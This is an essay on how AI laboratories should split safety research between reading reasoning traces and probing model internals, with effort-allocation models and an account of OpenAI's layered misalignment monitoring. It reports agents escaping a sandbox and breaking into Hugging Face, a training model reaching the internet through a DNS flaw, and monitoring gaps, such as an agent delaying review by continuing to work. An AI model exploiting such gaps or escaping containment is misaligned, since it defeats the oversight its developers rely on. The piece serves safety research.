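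Studies that compare trace monitors with probes give some reason to expect a larger gain. In Mirtaheri and Belkin's study, probes on activations from before the trace began predicted motivated reasoning about as well as a GPT-5 nano monitor that read the whole trace, and probes on activations from the end of the trace did better than the monitor. However, the researchers had removed traces that mentioned the hint, which are the easiest cases for a text monitor, and GPT-5 nano is a small model.

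Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) found in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* that a probe's advantage over monitors reading the trace depends on the task. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model to follow hints. On maths problems, its final answer contradicted the last calculation in its trace in 79% of cases where it relied on the hint and 4% of the others, so the monitors could match the probe. On common-sense questions, the model could write a plausible argument for either answer, and the probe did better.

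There is also evidence that much of a probe's accuracy may come from information that a good reader could find in the text. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, trained monitors to predict whether a hint or a planted instruction had changed a model's answer, with reasoning switched off. One monitor read the activations from the original run. Others read activations from the same model as it processed a paraphrase of the conversation, the same text in another format, or the same text with an added system prompt. Access to the original activations raised AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best alternative, though it helped noticeably more when paraphrasing the question changed the model's behaviour. The alternatives still used the model's activations, so the result doesn't show that a monitor reading only text would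 do as well.

None of these studies measured how much more misbehaviour a trace monitor and a probe catch together than the better of the two catches alone. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) listed combining probes with trace monitoring as future work, and an adequate measurement still seems to be missing. Researchers could train one monitor on traces, one on activations and one on both, using labels from outcomes. They would need to compare the three at the same false-positive rate, because stopping a run when either monitor flags it can also raise the false-positive rate. If the trace monitor flags 5% of honest runs and the probe flags 4%, the company could be stopping up to 9% of honest runs.

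Pachocki sees great value in combining ideas from trace and activation monitoring by training monitors with direct access to a network's internals, and says OpenAI is pursuing this. In one design, by Oldfield and colleagues, a small set of added weights switches on after a conversation ends and reads the activations the model has stored for all of it. With reasoning switched on, these would include the activations for the trace. But a monitor trained this way might rely on written admissions whenever they are available, and so learn little about misbehaviour the model doesn't write about. It would also produce a single score, so the company would need to keep a separate trace monitor to learn from conflicts between the trace and the activations.

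### Concepts that people lack

The case for using both methods is weakest if a model reasons in concepts that people don't have. Schulz (2025) lists "alien reasoning" among the threats to trace monitoring, alongside steganography, which hides a message in innocent text, and drift away from ordinary language. Suppose a far more capable agent manages the company's accounts using a notion of risk that no accountant has. In its trace, it might use an existing word for this notion, such as "tension", and a monitor would take the word in its usual sense.

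Internals methods might also return "tension" by mistake, because the Jacobian lens, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoder feature names all rely on existing words.

If a company knows which runs ended badly, it can train a probe to predict bad endings without naming the relevant concept or understanding what the agent was thinking. But someone still has to identify the bad endings. EleutherAI's team points out that an agent on a long task might deceive people through omissions or distorted reporting without making a single clearly false claim, and that such cases are hard to label.

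Ferreira and colleagues' results are tentative evidence that both methods could weaken together even without alien concepts. The researchers also tested two models that replace the written trace with a short series of activations. On common-sense questions, translating these activations into text gave mostly unreadable fragments. When they moved to a new set of questions, the probes' AUROC fell by 0.17 and 0.25 for these two models, compared with 0.05 for the model that wrote out its reasoning. The models are small, and their designs may not resemble those of future models.

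Models that learn from human text probably share most of our concepts, so it seems unlikely today that both methods would fail completely at the same time. This could become more likely as reinforcement learning takes models further from that text. Tests on current models wouldn't give much warning, because researchers can measure how correlated the two methods' failures are only on misbehaviour they can recognise. If the correlation is much higher for misbehaviour they can't recognise, a second method adds little protection, and limits on what an agent can do without approval become more valuable.

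## How to divide effort when the trajectory is unknown

A laboratory has to assign its researchers before it knows whether the next generation of agents will write readable traces. It can't postpone the decision, because the researchers will be working on something in the meantime. A simple model can show which beliefs should affect the split and roughly how much. The model is only an illustration, since nobody has measured its inputs.

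### A rule for the split

Let x be the share of effort that a laboratory gives to traces, which leaves 1 − x for internals. The best x depends on four quantities:

- p is the probability that legible deliberation will govern the decisions that matter. Otherwise, opaque deliberation or dispositions will govern them.
- a is how productive trace research is if legible deliberation governs.
- c is how productive internals research is if legible deliberation governs, for instance because a probe catches some tampering that the trace omits.
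- b is how productive internals research is if legible deliberation doesn't govern.

The model assumes that trace research is worthless if legible deliberation doesn't govern, and that each doubling of effort on a method adds the same amount of value. If legible deliberation does govern, doubling the effort on traces adds a × ln 2, or about 0.69a. The expected value of a split is then

V(x) = p[a ln x + c ln(1 − x)] + (1 − p)b ln(1 − x)

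At the best split, moving an hour of work from one method to the other gains nothing. Setting the derivative of V to zero gives

pa/x = [pc + (1 − p)b]/(1 − x)

The left side is the marginal return on trace research and the right side is the marginal return on internals research. Solving for x gives

x = pa / (pa + pc + (1 − p)b)

Each method therefore gets a share of effort proportional to its expected productivity.

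| p | a | b | c | Share for traces (x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 70% |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 58% |
| 0.7 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 54% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 36% |

If internals research helps only when legible deliberation doesn't govern, and both methods are equally productive, the share of effort for trace research equals p, the probability that legible deliberation governs. With p at 70%, that share drops to 58% if internals research is also fairly useful when legible deliberation governs. Trace research probably keeps some value when dispositions govern, because traces sometimes reveal them. Giving it a productivity of 0.2 in that case would raise the share from 58% to 60%.

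A moderate error in the split loses little value. In the first row of the table, dividing effort evenly instead of giving 70% to traces would lose as much value as cutting the whole budget by about 8%. Giving 90% to traces would be equivalent to a 14% cut. Mistaking a p of 0.7 for 0.65 would be equivalent to a cut of less than 1%, so a long argument over a few percentage points isn't worth a researcher's time.

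Large differences in productivity matter more. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) defines tractability as the expected fraction of a problem that doubling resources would solve, which is close to what a and b measure. Even within a hundredfold range, a and b could differ enough to change the split substantially. With p at 0.7 and c at zero, the trace share would be 96% if b were a tenth of a, and 19% if b were ten times a. A laboratory might learn more by testing whether its internals methods work than by refining its forecast of how agents will reason.

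### Why diminishing returns matter more than uncertainty

Suppose instead that returns were linear, so that the hundredth researcher on a method added as much as the first. With the values in the table's second row, each unit of effort would be worth 0.7 on traces and 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.51 on internals. The laboratory should then put everyone on traces, despite a 30% chance that the work would be useless. If p fell below about 59%, everyone should work on internals. Uncertainty about how agents will reason would affect which method the laboratory should choose, but wouldn't justify dividing effort between them.

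If V measures the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, it already counts the bad outcomes, so choosing a mixture with a lower V as insurance would make a catastrophe more likely. *Worldview Diversification*, in which the large philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving explains how it divides its money, notes that an investor who knew which stock would do best would buy only that stock, and that a philanthropist can take more risk than an investor because giving has no equivalent of bankruptcy. The funder argues that spreading money can increase its impact when returns diminish strongly enough to outweigh its confidence that one option is better. Its main reason for diversifying is disagreement about moral values, which has little bearing here because both kinds of research have much the same aim.

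There are reasons to expect research returns to diminish roughly as the formula assumes. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* models a problem that people solve once their total effort passes some threshold, when they don't know the threshold even to the nearest factor of ten. If every doubling between a minimum L and a maximum U is equally likely to contain the threshold, the chance of success by the time total effort reaches z is

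P(z) = ln(z/L) / ln(U/L)

Suppose a dependable deception probe would take between 10 and 1,000 researcher-years to develop. Each doubling of effort in that range then adds about 15 percentage points to the chance of success. A field that has put in 20 researcher-years needs 20 more for that gain, while one that has put in 200 needs 200 more.

In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt gets a similar result for a whole field, provided that the difficulty of its problems spans several orders of magnitude and the easy ones are worth about as much as the hard ones. He warns that the approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field, and he excludes fields in which one discovery is worth far more than the rest. Both exceptions could apply here, because trace monitoring became a named research topic only in 2025, and a reliable way to translate opaque deliberation into words might be worth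 more than everything else in interpretability.

Returns can also rise before they fall. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) considers methods that achieve little until they have a critical mass of researchers. The community should pursue both methods if it has enough people for both to reach their full potential, but if either would need everyone available, it should put everyone on the more promising one. A laboratory with ten researchers might therefore do better with one team than with two that are each too small to build working tools.

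### What the internals share should pay for

The formula combines opaque deliberation and dispositions in a single probability, 1 − p. Suppose a forecaster with p at 0.7 gives dispositions a 20% probability and opaque deliberation 10%, then swaps the two. In the simplest case, the trace share stays at 70%. But if a laboratory has ten researchers and divides the three on internals in proportion to these probabilities, it should move one of its two dispositions researchers to opaque deliberation, which previously had one.

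These researchers would do different work. For opaque deliberation, Google DeepMind's interpretability team suggests translating a model's silent reasoning into ordinary language. For dispositions, its suggestions include model diffing, which compares a model before and after training to find what changed, and tracing a behaviour back to the training examples that caused it. Some research on dispositions also involves reading a lot of text. The team has used language models to search records of Gemini 3 Pro's reinforcement learning for strange behaviour, reasoning that any behaviour the training reinforced probably appeared in them.

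The two kinds of internals work may also differ in productivity. If research on opaque deliberation is only half as productive today, because researchers lack good examples to study, the forecaster's change of mind raises the trace share from 74% to 78%. A laboratory could therefore be right to respond to worries about opaque reasoning by hiring more trace researchers for a while, if the work on opaque reasoning would go much better once suitable models exist.

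### The field's split and one laboratory's choice

The formula gives the best split for a whole field, so a laboratory that applies it only to its own staff can leave the field with a worse split than necessary. Suppose 80 researchers elsewhere work on traces and 20 on internals, and a laboratory is hiring ten more. If the best share for traces is 58%, about 64 of the resulting 110 researchers should work on traces. There are already 80, so all ten hires should work on internals. If the other researchers were instead split 55 on traces and 45 on internals, nine of the ten hires should work on traces.

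Topics within a method can also be neglected, and a laboratory that only counted interpretability researchers would miss this. DeepMind's team considers the interpretability of reasoning models extremely neglected, because most mechanistic methods implicitly study one pass through the network, while the most interesting behaviour of current models develops over thousands of tokens.

Individual researchers can create a bad split even if each makes a sensible choice. Kitcher imagines chemists who can look for a molecule's structure by X-ray crystallography or by building physical models. Everyone agrees that crystallography gives each chemist the better chance, so everyone uses it. In one version of his model, n chemists using a method succeed with probability P(1 − e^(−kn)), where P is the method's chance with unlimited effort and k is how quickly it responds to more people. To keep the algebra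 simple, Kitcher assumes that at most one of the methods can work. With N chemists in total, the community should use both methods if

ln P₁ − ln P₂ < kN

Suppose crystallography has a P of 0.6, model building has a P of 0.3, k is 0.05 and there are 40 chemists. The logarithms of the two P values differ by 0.69, which is less than the kN of 2, so the chemists should split between the methods. The best split is about 27 on crystallography and 13 on model building, which gives a 59% chance of success, compared with 52% if all 40 use crystallography. With only ten chemists, kN is 0.5 and they should all use crystallography. A growing field should therefore become more willing to support its less promising method.

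A model this simple may not be a good guide to real communities. *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a summary of research by Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon, reports that models like Kitcher's behave quite differently when two of their main assumptions are weakened slightly. A researcher trying to choose the method that needs more people would also have to know how many already work on each, which is hard to learn when much of the work happens inside companies.

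The best division of effort also depends on researchers' relative skills. Suppose a laboratory wants one person on each method. Ana would produce 4 units of useful work on traces or 3 on internals, while Ben would produce 3 on traces or 1 on internals. Ana is better than Ben at both, but she should work on internals, because that gives 3 + 3 = 6 units in total, while the other arrangement gives 4 + 1 = 5. For someone who is unusually good at one kind of research, this difference in skill can easily outweigh a small imbalance in the field.

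### Lead times

The formula also treats research as if it produced results immediately. Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Global Priorities Project, 2014) considers what kinds of work to do early and late when a danger may be decades away. His main reason to wait is that the further off a problem is, the harder it is to know what will help, which he calls nearsightedness. Ord thinks that specific research done now could plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, because it might address the wrong problem or become much easier with better tools.

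He also gives four reasons to start early. People can change course more easily before they have gone far in the wrong direction, skills learned early stay useful for longer, and early recruits can attract others. The fourth is serial depth, which means that some projects have stages that can't overlap.

Most work on preserving traces tries to change how AI develops. Evidence that a training method damages traces is therefore worth more before developers have built their products around that method. By contrast, a tool for translating the activations of a network that nobody has designed yet is clearly hard to build well now, because researchers can't foresee what it will need to do.

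The best argument for starting some internals work anyway is that it requires a long series of steps. To build a monitor, researchers need a model to study, then labelled cases, then a method, then tests on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose this takes three years, and agents switch to opaque deliberation in two. A laboratory that starts now will have its monitor a year after the switch, while one that waits for the switch will have it three years after. Doubling the second laboratory's team might not save much time, because each step depends on the one before.

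When Ord was writing, surveyed experts' median estimates gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040 or 2050, so he assumed that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. If important architecture decisions are only a year or two away, there is less reason to put off specific research. There is also less reason to spend the time on recruitment, since a new researcher may need that long to become productive.

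### The option to switch later

A laboratory that can move people later doesn't have to get the first assignment right. Suppose it has one researcher for two years. A year of research is worth 1 if it suits the way agents turn out to reason and 0 if it doesn't, and the laboratory finds out which after the first year. If p, the probability that research on traces is the kind that suits, is 0.7 and the researcher can't switch, starting on traces is worth 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 and starting on internals is worth 0.3 × 2 = 0.6.

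Now suppose the researcher can switch, but needs half a year of retraining to go from traces to internals and none to go the other way. Starting on traces is then worth 1.4 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.55, and starting on internals is worth 0.6 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.3. The option to switch makes the gap much smaller. At p = 0.6 it removes the gap, although starting on traces would be clearly better without it. When the forecast is close, a laboratory should prefer the work that researchers can more easily switch out of.

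The assumption about retraining is plausible but untested. DeepMind's interpretability team supervised *Thought Anchors* and *Thought Branches*, so interpretability researchers can evidently do trace research. There is less evidence that trace researchers can quickly learn to work on internals. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (2015) points out that moving scientists from one method to another is difficult in practice, and concludes that communities should plan training and recruitment carefully. A laboratory could keep a few people working on internals even when the formula allots little effort to internals, so that they can train others if traces get worse.

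Coefficient Giving similarly argues for working in several areas at once, so that it can move money quickly when the evidence changes. This is easier for a large funder than for a small laboratory, and Coefficient Giving says that smaller donors can sensibly concentrate on one area.

A laboratory can move people to trace research later, but they will have much less to read if every major developer has by then adopted an architecture that does long reasoning in activations. Research on preserving traces therefore has to be done before that happens, a deadline that most internals research doesn't have.

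### Working on what may come first

When a problem might arrive early, only the people working on it now can help, whereas a problem that arrives later will also get the attention of future researchers. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, uses this to compare safety research for AI that arrives within 20 years (S) with research for AI that arrives in the 50 years after that (L). If returns are logarithmic, the value of a little extra work on S relative to L is

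v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work would be to it, and r is the total work people will have done on it by the time they need a solution. Cotton-Barratt collected five to eight guesses for each ratio from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. By these estimates, extra work on the early case was 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3 times as valuable, even though that case was much less likely.

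The result assumes that work today has no effect on how much others do later. In a second model, work on a problem attracts more work at a constant rate, so an extra unit adds more to a problem the less people have done on it so far. The median guess was that people had done three times as much on the late case as on the early one. The value of work on the early case relative to the late one was then 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which still favours the late case. Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to lie between the two models. He also notes that the conclusion depends heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns, and that using another person's guesses could reverse it.

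For traces and internals, the argument favours working on whichever problem will arrive first. If dangerous agents appear while models still write long, readable traces, that supports trace research now, because only today's researchers can prepare trace monitors for those agents, while later researchers will have real opaque systems to study. But if opaque deliberation is already close, as Astra's jump in no-trace capability suggests it might be, it will arrive first and with little preparation. A laboratory could therefore think opaque deliberation fairly unlikely in the next two years and still find extra work on it more valuable than extra work on traces.

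### Research that AI systems can do

AI systems are starting to do some of this research themselves, and they should help most where a computer can score the results. An agent can run thousands of hint experiments or test many probe designs against a fixed set of labelled cases. Redwood Research's automated rerun of the hint experiments on thirty models is an early example. Its main weakness was that nobody had checked the judge by hand, a task that automation still leaves to people.

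Making researchers more productive doesn't necessarily change the best split. If automation makes every trace researcher ten times as productive, ln x in the formula becomes ln 10x, which equals ln 10 + ln x. Since ln 10 is the same for every x, the best split stays the same. But if agents do the work without people, they have the same effect as the 80 trace researchers at other laboratories in the earlier example, and people should move to whatever the agents can't do.

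Reading traces and studying internals both include some work that a computer can score and some that it can't. For traces, the work it can't score might include deciding which training practices are acceptable and persuading developers to follow them. For internals, it might include labelling difficult cases of deception, or noticing that a probe has learned to detect something other than deception. The prospect of automation is therefore more useful for choosing projects than for choosing between the two methods.

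It is also a reason to delay, because a laboratory that expects agents to search through probe designs cheaply next year has less reason to assign a person to that work today. This holds only if the agents can be trusted to work on their own monitors. DeepMind's team thinks it is worth learning now how to automate interpretability, so that safety research can keep up if AI speeds up capabilities research.

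### Preserving traces while they last

Some researchers would use traces as much as possible now and work to keep them readable. The evidence so far favours this in the short term. Monitors that read traces usually do much better than those given only actions, and companies can use them without first solving interpretability. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda says that methods such as trace monitoring seem to offer easier gains for the first AI systems powerful enough to transform society.

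The formula treats p as fixed, but successful work on preserving traces raises it. Suppose a laboratory has a 90% chance of catching sabotage if traces stay readable and a 60% chance if they don't. Raising p by 10 percentage points then raises the overall chance by 3 points, even if the monitors don't improve. Research on what damages traces could be worth funding for this reason alone, if developers are willing to act on the findings.

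But trace monitors may fail on the systems where they are most needed. A researcher in AI control, which tries to get useful work from models safely even if they are misaligned, commented on Nanda's post that trace monitoring is a great method when available. However, the researcher thought it reasonably likely that the models most in need of control would reason in a form people can't read, and said their group's research had mostly assumed that no trace would be available.

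This objection applies more strongly to building better trace monitors than to preserving traces. A monitor tuned to the style of this year's traces may be useless in two years, whereas an agreement to limit unwritten reasoning could keep many later monitors useful. A laboratory with a low p should therefore shift its work on traces from improving monitors to finding and preventing damage to the traces, as long as it still has a realistic chance of influencing developers.

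### Reducing dependence on traces

A competing view is that laboratories should use traces today but plan for a future without them, and invest much more in reading internal states. One commercial argument for this is that readable reasoning was a lucky side effect of making models more capable, and developers will be under pressure to give it up if another way of reasoning works better.

A more basic argument is that no model can write down all its computation. Even a ban on looped layers would leave the computation within each forward pass unwritten. On this view, monitors will eventually have to read internals. It is therefore a mistake to expect rapid progress in everything else while relying on models to stay as bad at misleading their monitors as they are today.

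Both arguments give good reasons to expect less from traces, but they don't show that more internals research would fill the gap. Suppose a laboratory becomes pessimistic and lowers p from 0.7 to 0.3, and also concludes that internals research is only 30% as productive as trace research would be in the legible case (b = 0.3). With c at zero, the formula gives traces 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 59% of the effort. The case for internals depends on b as much as on p, and the evidence about b is mixed. Probes work well on harmful requests, but deception probes have failed on unfamiliar data.

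A monitor doesn't necessarily need to read the computation that a model leaves out of its reasoning trace. Most of what a network computes has nothing to do with misbehaviour, and a monitor can sometimes judge an action without knowing its cause. The argument for studying internals is most convincing when both the trace and the action look innocent, as when an agent secretly holds back on a research task. A laboratory that accepts this argument should focus its internals research on such cases and be ready to drop methods that can't outperform a monitor that reads only text.

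### Combining methods without expecting either to be reliable

Nanda used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. He now thinks that, without a major breakthrough, neither interpretability nor methods based on inputs and outputs, including trace monitoring, will provide such safeguards for systems far more intelligent than people. He mainly objects to the double standard of pointing out, rightly, that a deceptive model can fake its behaviour while assuming that tools for reading its internals don't have equally serious problems.

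Nanda tentatively suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophic outcome. Three monitors that each missed 10% of attempts would reach this if their misses were independent, since 0.1³ is 0.1%. If they tended to miss the same attempts, 99.9% would be much harder to reach. Nanda therefore recommends combining imperfect methods to raise the chance of catching misalignment and make deception harder. He considers this worthwhile even if none of them works on a superintelligence, because earlier systems could be dangerous too.

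This is the most defensible of the three views because it doesn't depend on a confident forecast of how models will reason, or on either method becoming reliable. It also fits the formula, in which diminishing returns favour a mixture. But it doesn't determine how large each part should be, and people could use it to justify funding a little of everything. A method is worth including only if it catches something the others miss, and nobody has adequately measured this for traces and probes on the same cases.

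The evidence from a mixture of the two approaches may also have to convince people outside the laboratory. A company that finds its model is scheming may need to persuade executives or regulators to stop using the model. The commenter who works on AI control doubted that evidence from internals would persuade them. A plan written in plain English would probably be more persuasive than a probe's score, so traces have some extra value while they last. DeepMind's team hopes that interpretability can help build a rigorous case from several kinds of evidence.

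The mixture can also include control measures, such as limiting an agent's permissions, which can help however the agent reasons. Suppose research on these has an expected productivity of 0.5, compared with 0.7 for traces and 0.51 for internals, as in the table's second row. Dividing effort in proportion gives traces 41%, internals 30% and control measures 29%, or about four, three and three of the laboratory's ten researchers. If the laboratory also expected trace and internals monitors to tend to miss the same kinds of misbehaviour, it should move more of its people to control.

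## How laboratories and funders have divided their effort, 2024 to 2026

Outsiders can't check how any laboratory divides its researchers among trace research, internals and control measures. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't appear to publish how much they spend on each, so outsiders have to infer their priorities from public statements, scattered facts about staff and money, publications, and the systems the companies run.

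### What each kind of evidence can show

A company's strategy statement shows what its leaders want staff, rivals and governments to expect. Such statements are easy to find and take little effort to make. In *How we measure alignment* (December 2026), OpenAI promised to keep investing "substantial resources" in measuring alignment but named no sum.

Staffing and funding are the closest measures of the effort that the formula divides, but figures are scarce and hard to interpret. In *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, Astral Codex Ten puts the funding that followed the breakthroughs of 2023 at tens of millions of dollars, but doesn't break it down by organisation or year. Job titles are also an unreliable guide to what staff work on, since Google DeepMind's interpretability team supervised some of the best-known research on traces.

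Publications show work that a company finished and was willing to release. They lag behind staffing decisions, and some take far more effort than others. Signing a joint paper takes especially little effort. Both Pachocki, whose company relies heavily on traces, and Nanda, whose team studies internals, signed the 2025 agenda paper by Korbak and colleagues.

A company that uses a method in a working system trusts it enough to pay for running it. But use is a poor measure of research effort, because a method that nobody can use yet may need more researchers than one that already works.

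Suppose a laboratory has six people working on reasoning traces and four on model internals. In one year it publishes two papers on traces and five on internals, and it runs one monitor of each kind. Traces then account for 60% of its staff, 29% of its papers and 50% of its monitors. Only the staff share measures how the laboratory divided its effort, and laboratories don't publish that figure.

### OpenAI's "primary bet"

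OpenAI committed early to monitoring reasoning traces. In *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), it said trace monitoring may be one of the few tools people will have for overseeing superhuman models, and advised developers not to put strong training pressure on traces. In a September 2026 essay, Pachocki called trace monitoring the company's "primary bet".

Trace monitoring is OpenAI's main bet specifically for testing whether alignment training worked. Pachocki argues that developers have to test this because nobody has a satisfactory theory of how a model will generalise from its training to new situations, and nobody is likely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. He considers the ability to test arguably even more important than the training techniques. He says OpenAI also invests heavily in alignment training, both in rewarding good behaviour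 during reinforcement learning and in shaping what a model takes from pretraining. The bet on trace monitoring therefore doesn't show that most of OpenAI's alignment researchers work on traces.

He makes the bet because a model has no direct incentive to keep bad objectives out of its trace if its training rewards depend only on outcomes, not on the reasoning. He doesn't expect a model to write out tendencies it can act on without the trace. He hopes to monitor the extra capability it gets from reasoning, which is close to the argument from necessity.

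Pachocki also says that OpenAI hid o1-preview's trace from users mainly to avoid pressure to supervise the trace, and secondarily to stop competitors from training on it. The company's 2024 announcement gave both kinds of reason but ranked them less clearly. Pachocki was in a position to know, but he wrote two years later, when monitorability had become a public controversy.

OpenAI's later actions fit the statement. It published monitorability evaluations in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, GPT-5.4 Thinking was the first model whose system card included a controllability score, which was 0.3% for traces of 10,000 characters. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment.

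By then Pachocki had also written that OpenAI's ability to rely on traces was "progressively diminishing" and that he expected progress in AI to be increasingly limited by how much monitoring could be trusted. In a passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI said that if later generations lose monitorability at a similar rate, it would probably soon have much less confidence that its current monitors could detect many forms of misaligned behaviour.

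According to the same passage, OpenAI researchers were investigating whether they could reverse the increase in controllability, testing defences against misbehaviour that needs no trace, and looking into alternatives such as activation monitoring. Only the last clearly moves towards internals. The first is more trace research, and Pachocki likewise hopes to make traces more monitorable by learning how different training objectives interact. OpenAI's statements therefore describe expanding into internals but don't announce a cut in trace research.

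### Probes before readers

In *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, OpenAI described an internal monitoring system that starts with activation probes. The Spanish-language technology site Diario TI gives a detailed account in *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*. Each layer uses more computing than the one before and looks at fewer cases:

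- Layer 0 consists of activation probes. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible, even at the cost of false alarms, and also passes on a random 5% of the traffic that they don't flag.
- Layer 1 is a language model that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning trace and tool use, with the same context that the agent had.
- Layer 2 is an investigating agent that can read the agent's whole history and run code in an isolated environment. One version looks for cases that need intervention, and another for behaviour worth studying.
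- Layer 3, for sensitive work, compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

Here the probe and the reviewer normally both have to catch a case, whereas in the other arrangement a company stops any run that either a probe or a trace monitor flags. With the earlier miss rates of 30% for the probe and 20% for the trace monitor, and again with independent misses, the probe flags 70 of 100 tampering runs, and the random sample adds 1.5 of the other 30. The reviewer then recognises 80% of those 71.5 runs, or about 57. The first two layers therefore miss 43% of the tampering, compared with 6% when either alarm is enough and 20% when the reviewer reads everything.

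Tuning the probe to catch more tampering helps a lot. If it misses only 5%, about 24% gets past the two layers. That is slightly worse than having the reviewer read everything, but it costs far less. The savings could pay for a stronger reviewer, and a reviewer that knows why the probe raised an alarm might look more closely. OpenAI's reviewer also sees tool use, so it can catch a harmful action that doesn't appear in the trace. Diario TI notes that OpenAI's text doesn't give detection rates, so outsiders can't put real numbers into this calculation.

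The random sample is more useful for estimating how many cases the probes miss than for catching those cases. OpenAI said it was still evaluating whether the probes detect unfamiliar forms of misalignment. If the reviewer confirmed three cases in the 5% sample, OpenAI could estimate that the probes had missed about 60 cases in all the traffic they passed. But each missed case would have only a 5% chance of reaching the reviewer.

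The system is therefore weaker evidence of a shift toward studying model internals than the order of its layers suggests. The probes select cases for review, but a model that reads text usually determines whether something is wrong. If an agent's trace and actions both look harmless, Layer 1 could dismiss a correct alarm from the probes.

*OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents* describes the company's earlier system, in which GPT-5.4 reviewed the work of internal coding agents in the background. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI later paused internal access to a model built for long tasks because the model failed in ways that existing evaluations hadn't captured. The company added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access. OpenAI acknowledges that its misalignment monitors weren't switched on during the cybersecurity evaluations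 in which the Hugging Face incident began.

OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run, evaluation and tool-using environment for models at least as capable as Astra, and all internal use of Codex, its coding agent. When it replayed the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident, it got an alert about 30 minutes after the point where the agents escaped their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI did this reconstruction itself, after it knew what to look for, so a real case in September is better evidence. A model in training used a flaw in the handling of domain-name requests to reach the internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

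Staff time is also a bottleneck. False alarms are common enough that OpenAI notifies staff at night only about alerts from frontier training. Other alerts wait for working hours, and OpenAI has turned off such notifications for internal Codex traffic.

METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks in July and August testing OpenAI's monitoring system as it was before the expansion. They found that about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July, because the system didn't check the points where software condenses a long session to save space. The monitor also ran only when an agent handed control back to the user, so an agent could postpone review by continuing to work. Two settings controlled by the user's software could turn off monitoring for new agents. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the flaws.

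Better probes or more readable traces would fix none of these. If a monitor catches 80% of tampering in the traffic it receives but never receives 10% of the traffic, it catches 72% overall, assuming tampering is equally common in the traffic it misses. Making sure every event reaches the monitor would recover the other eight percentage points without any advance in either kind of research.

### Outside researchers at OpenAI

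OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November 2026, gives a little evidence about staff. The company invited four organisations to assess it from the inside. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in its alignment evaluations. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse models during training runs, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will also publish findings.

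The fourth, Apollo Research, will test four claims, including that reasoning behind any attempt at subversion would be detectable. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo is sending six people for four months, or 24 person-months. Much of the work concerns training incentives and behaviour, so this total can't be counted as trace research.

One of the four organisations will specialise in studying model internals, which shows that OpenAI wants such work during training, though it may not make up a quarter of the effort. Mowshowitz approves of the choice of assessors but argues that they are getting less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

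OpenAI's account of how it measures alignment, published two and a half weeks later, describes fixed evaluations, observation of models in training and real use, and AI agents that search for ways to make a model misbehave. None of these approaches requires reading activations, though the agents could in principle do so. Goodfire's work may later add a fourth approach, but at the end of 2026 OpenAI's stated methods for measuring alignment were mostly behavioural.

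### The dismissal of three researchers

Korbak, Balesni and Wang had pressed for commitments to preserve monitorability. In accounts reported by Understanding AI, they say OpenAI dismissed them around the start of October 2026 and gave them different reasons.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which the company had invited to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He added that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to suggest that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies sharing any.

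Wang's case concerned access to an executive's email. According to Wang, OpenAI had granted the access for recruiting and then failed to act on a request to remove it. After opening a sensitive message by mistake, Wang told the executive within minutes and asked again for the access to be removed.

OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that an investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". After they disputed this in an open letter, the company published an unsigned statement from its "research leaders" accusing them of a "significant breach of trust". The company said that the dismissals weren't about raising safety concerns and that it encourages internal discussion of such concerns. The three also denied rumours inside the company that they had told The Information about Astra's design.

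The two sides agree that the stated reasons concerned the handling of information, but they dispute whether the researchers broke the rules and whether those reasons were the real ones. The public evidence doesn't settle either question, since OpenAI hasn't made its investigation public and the researchers can't prove a motive that the company denies.

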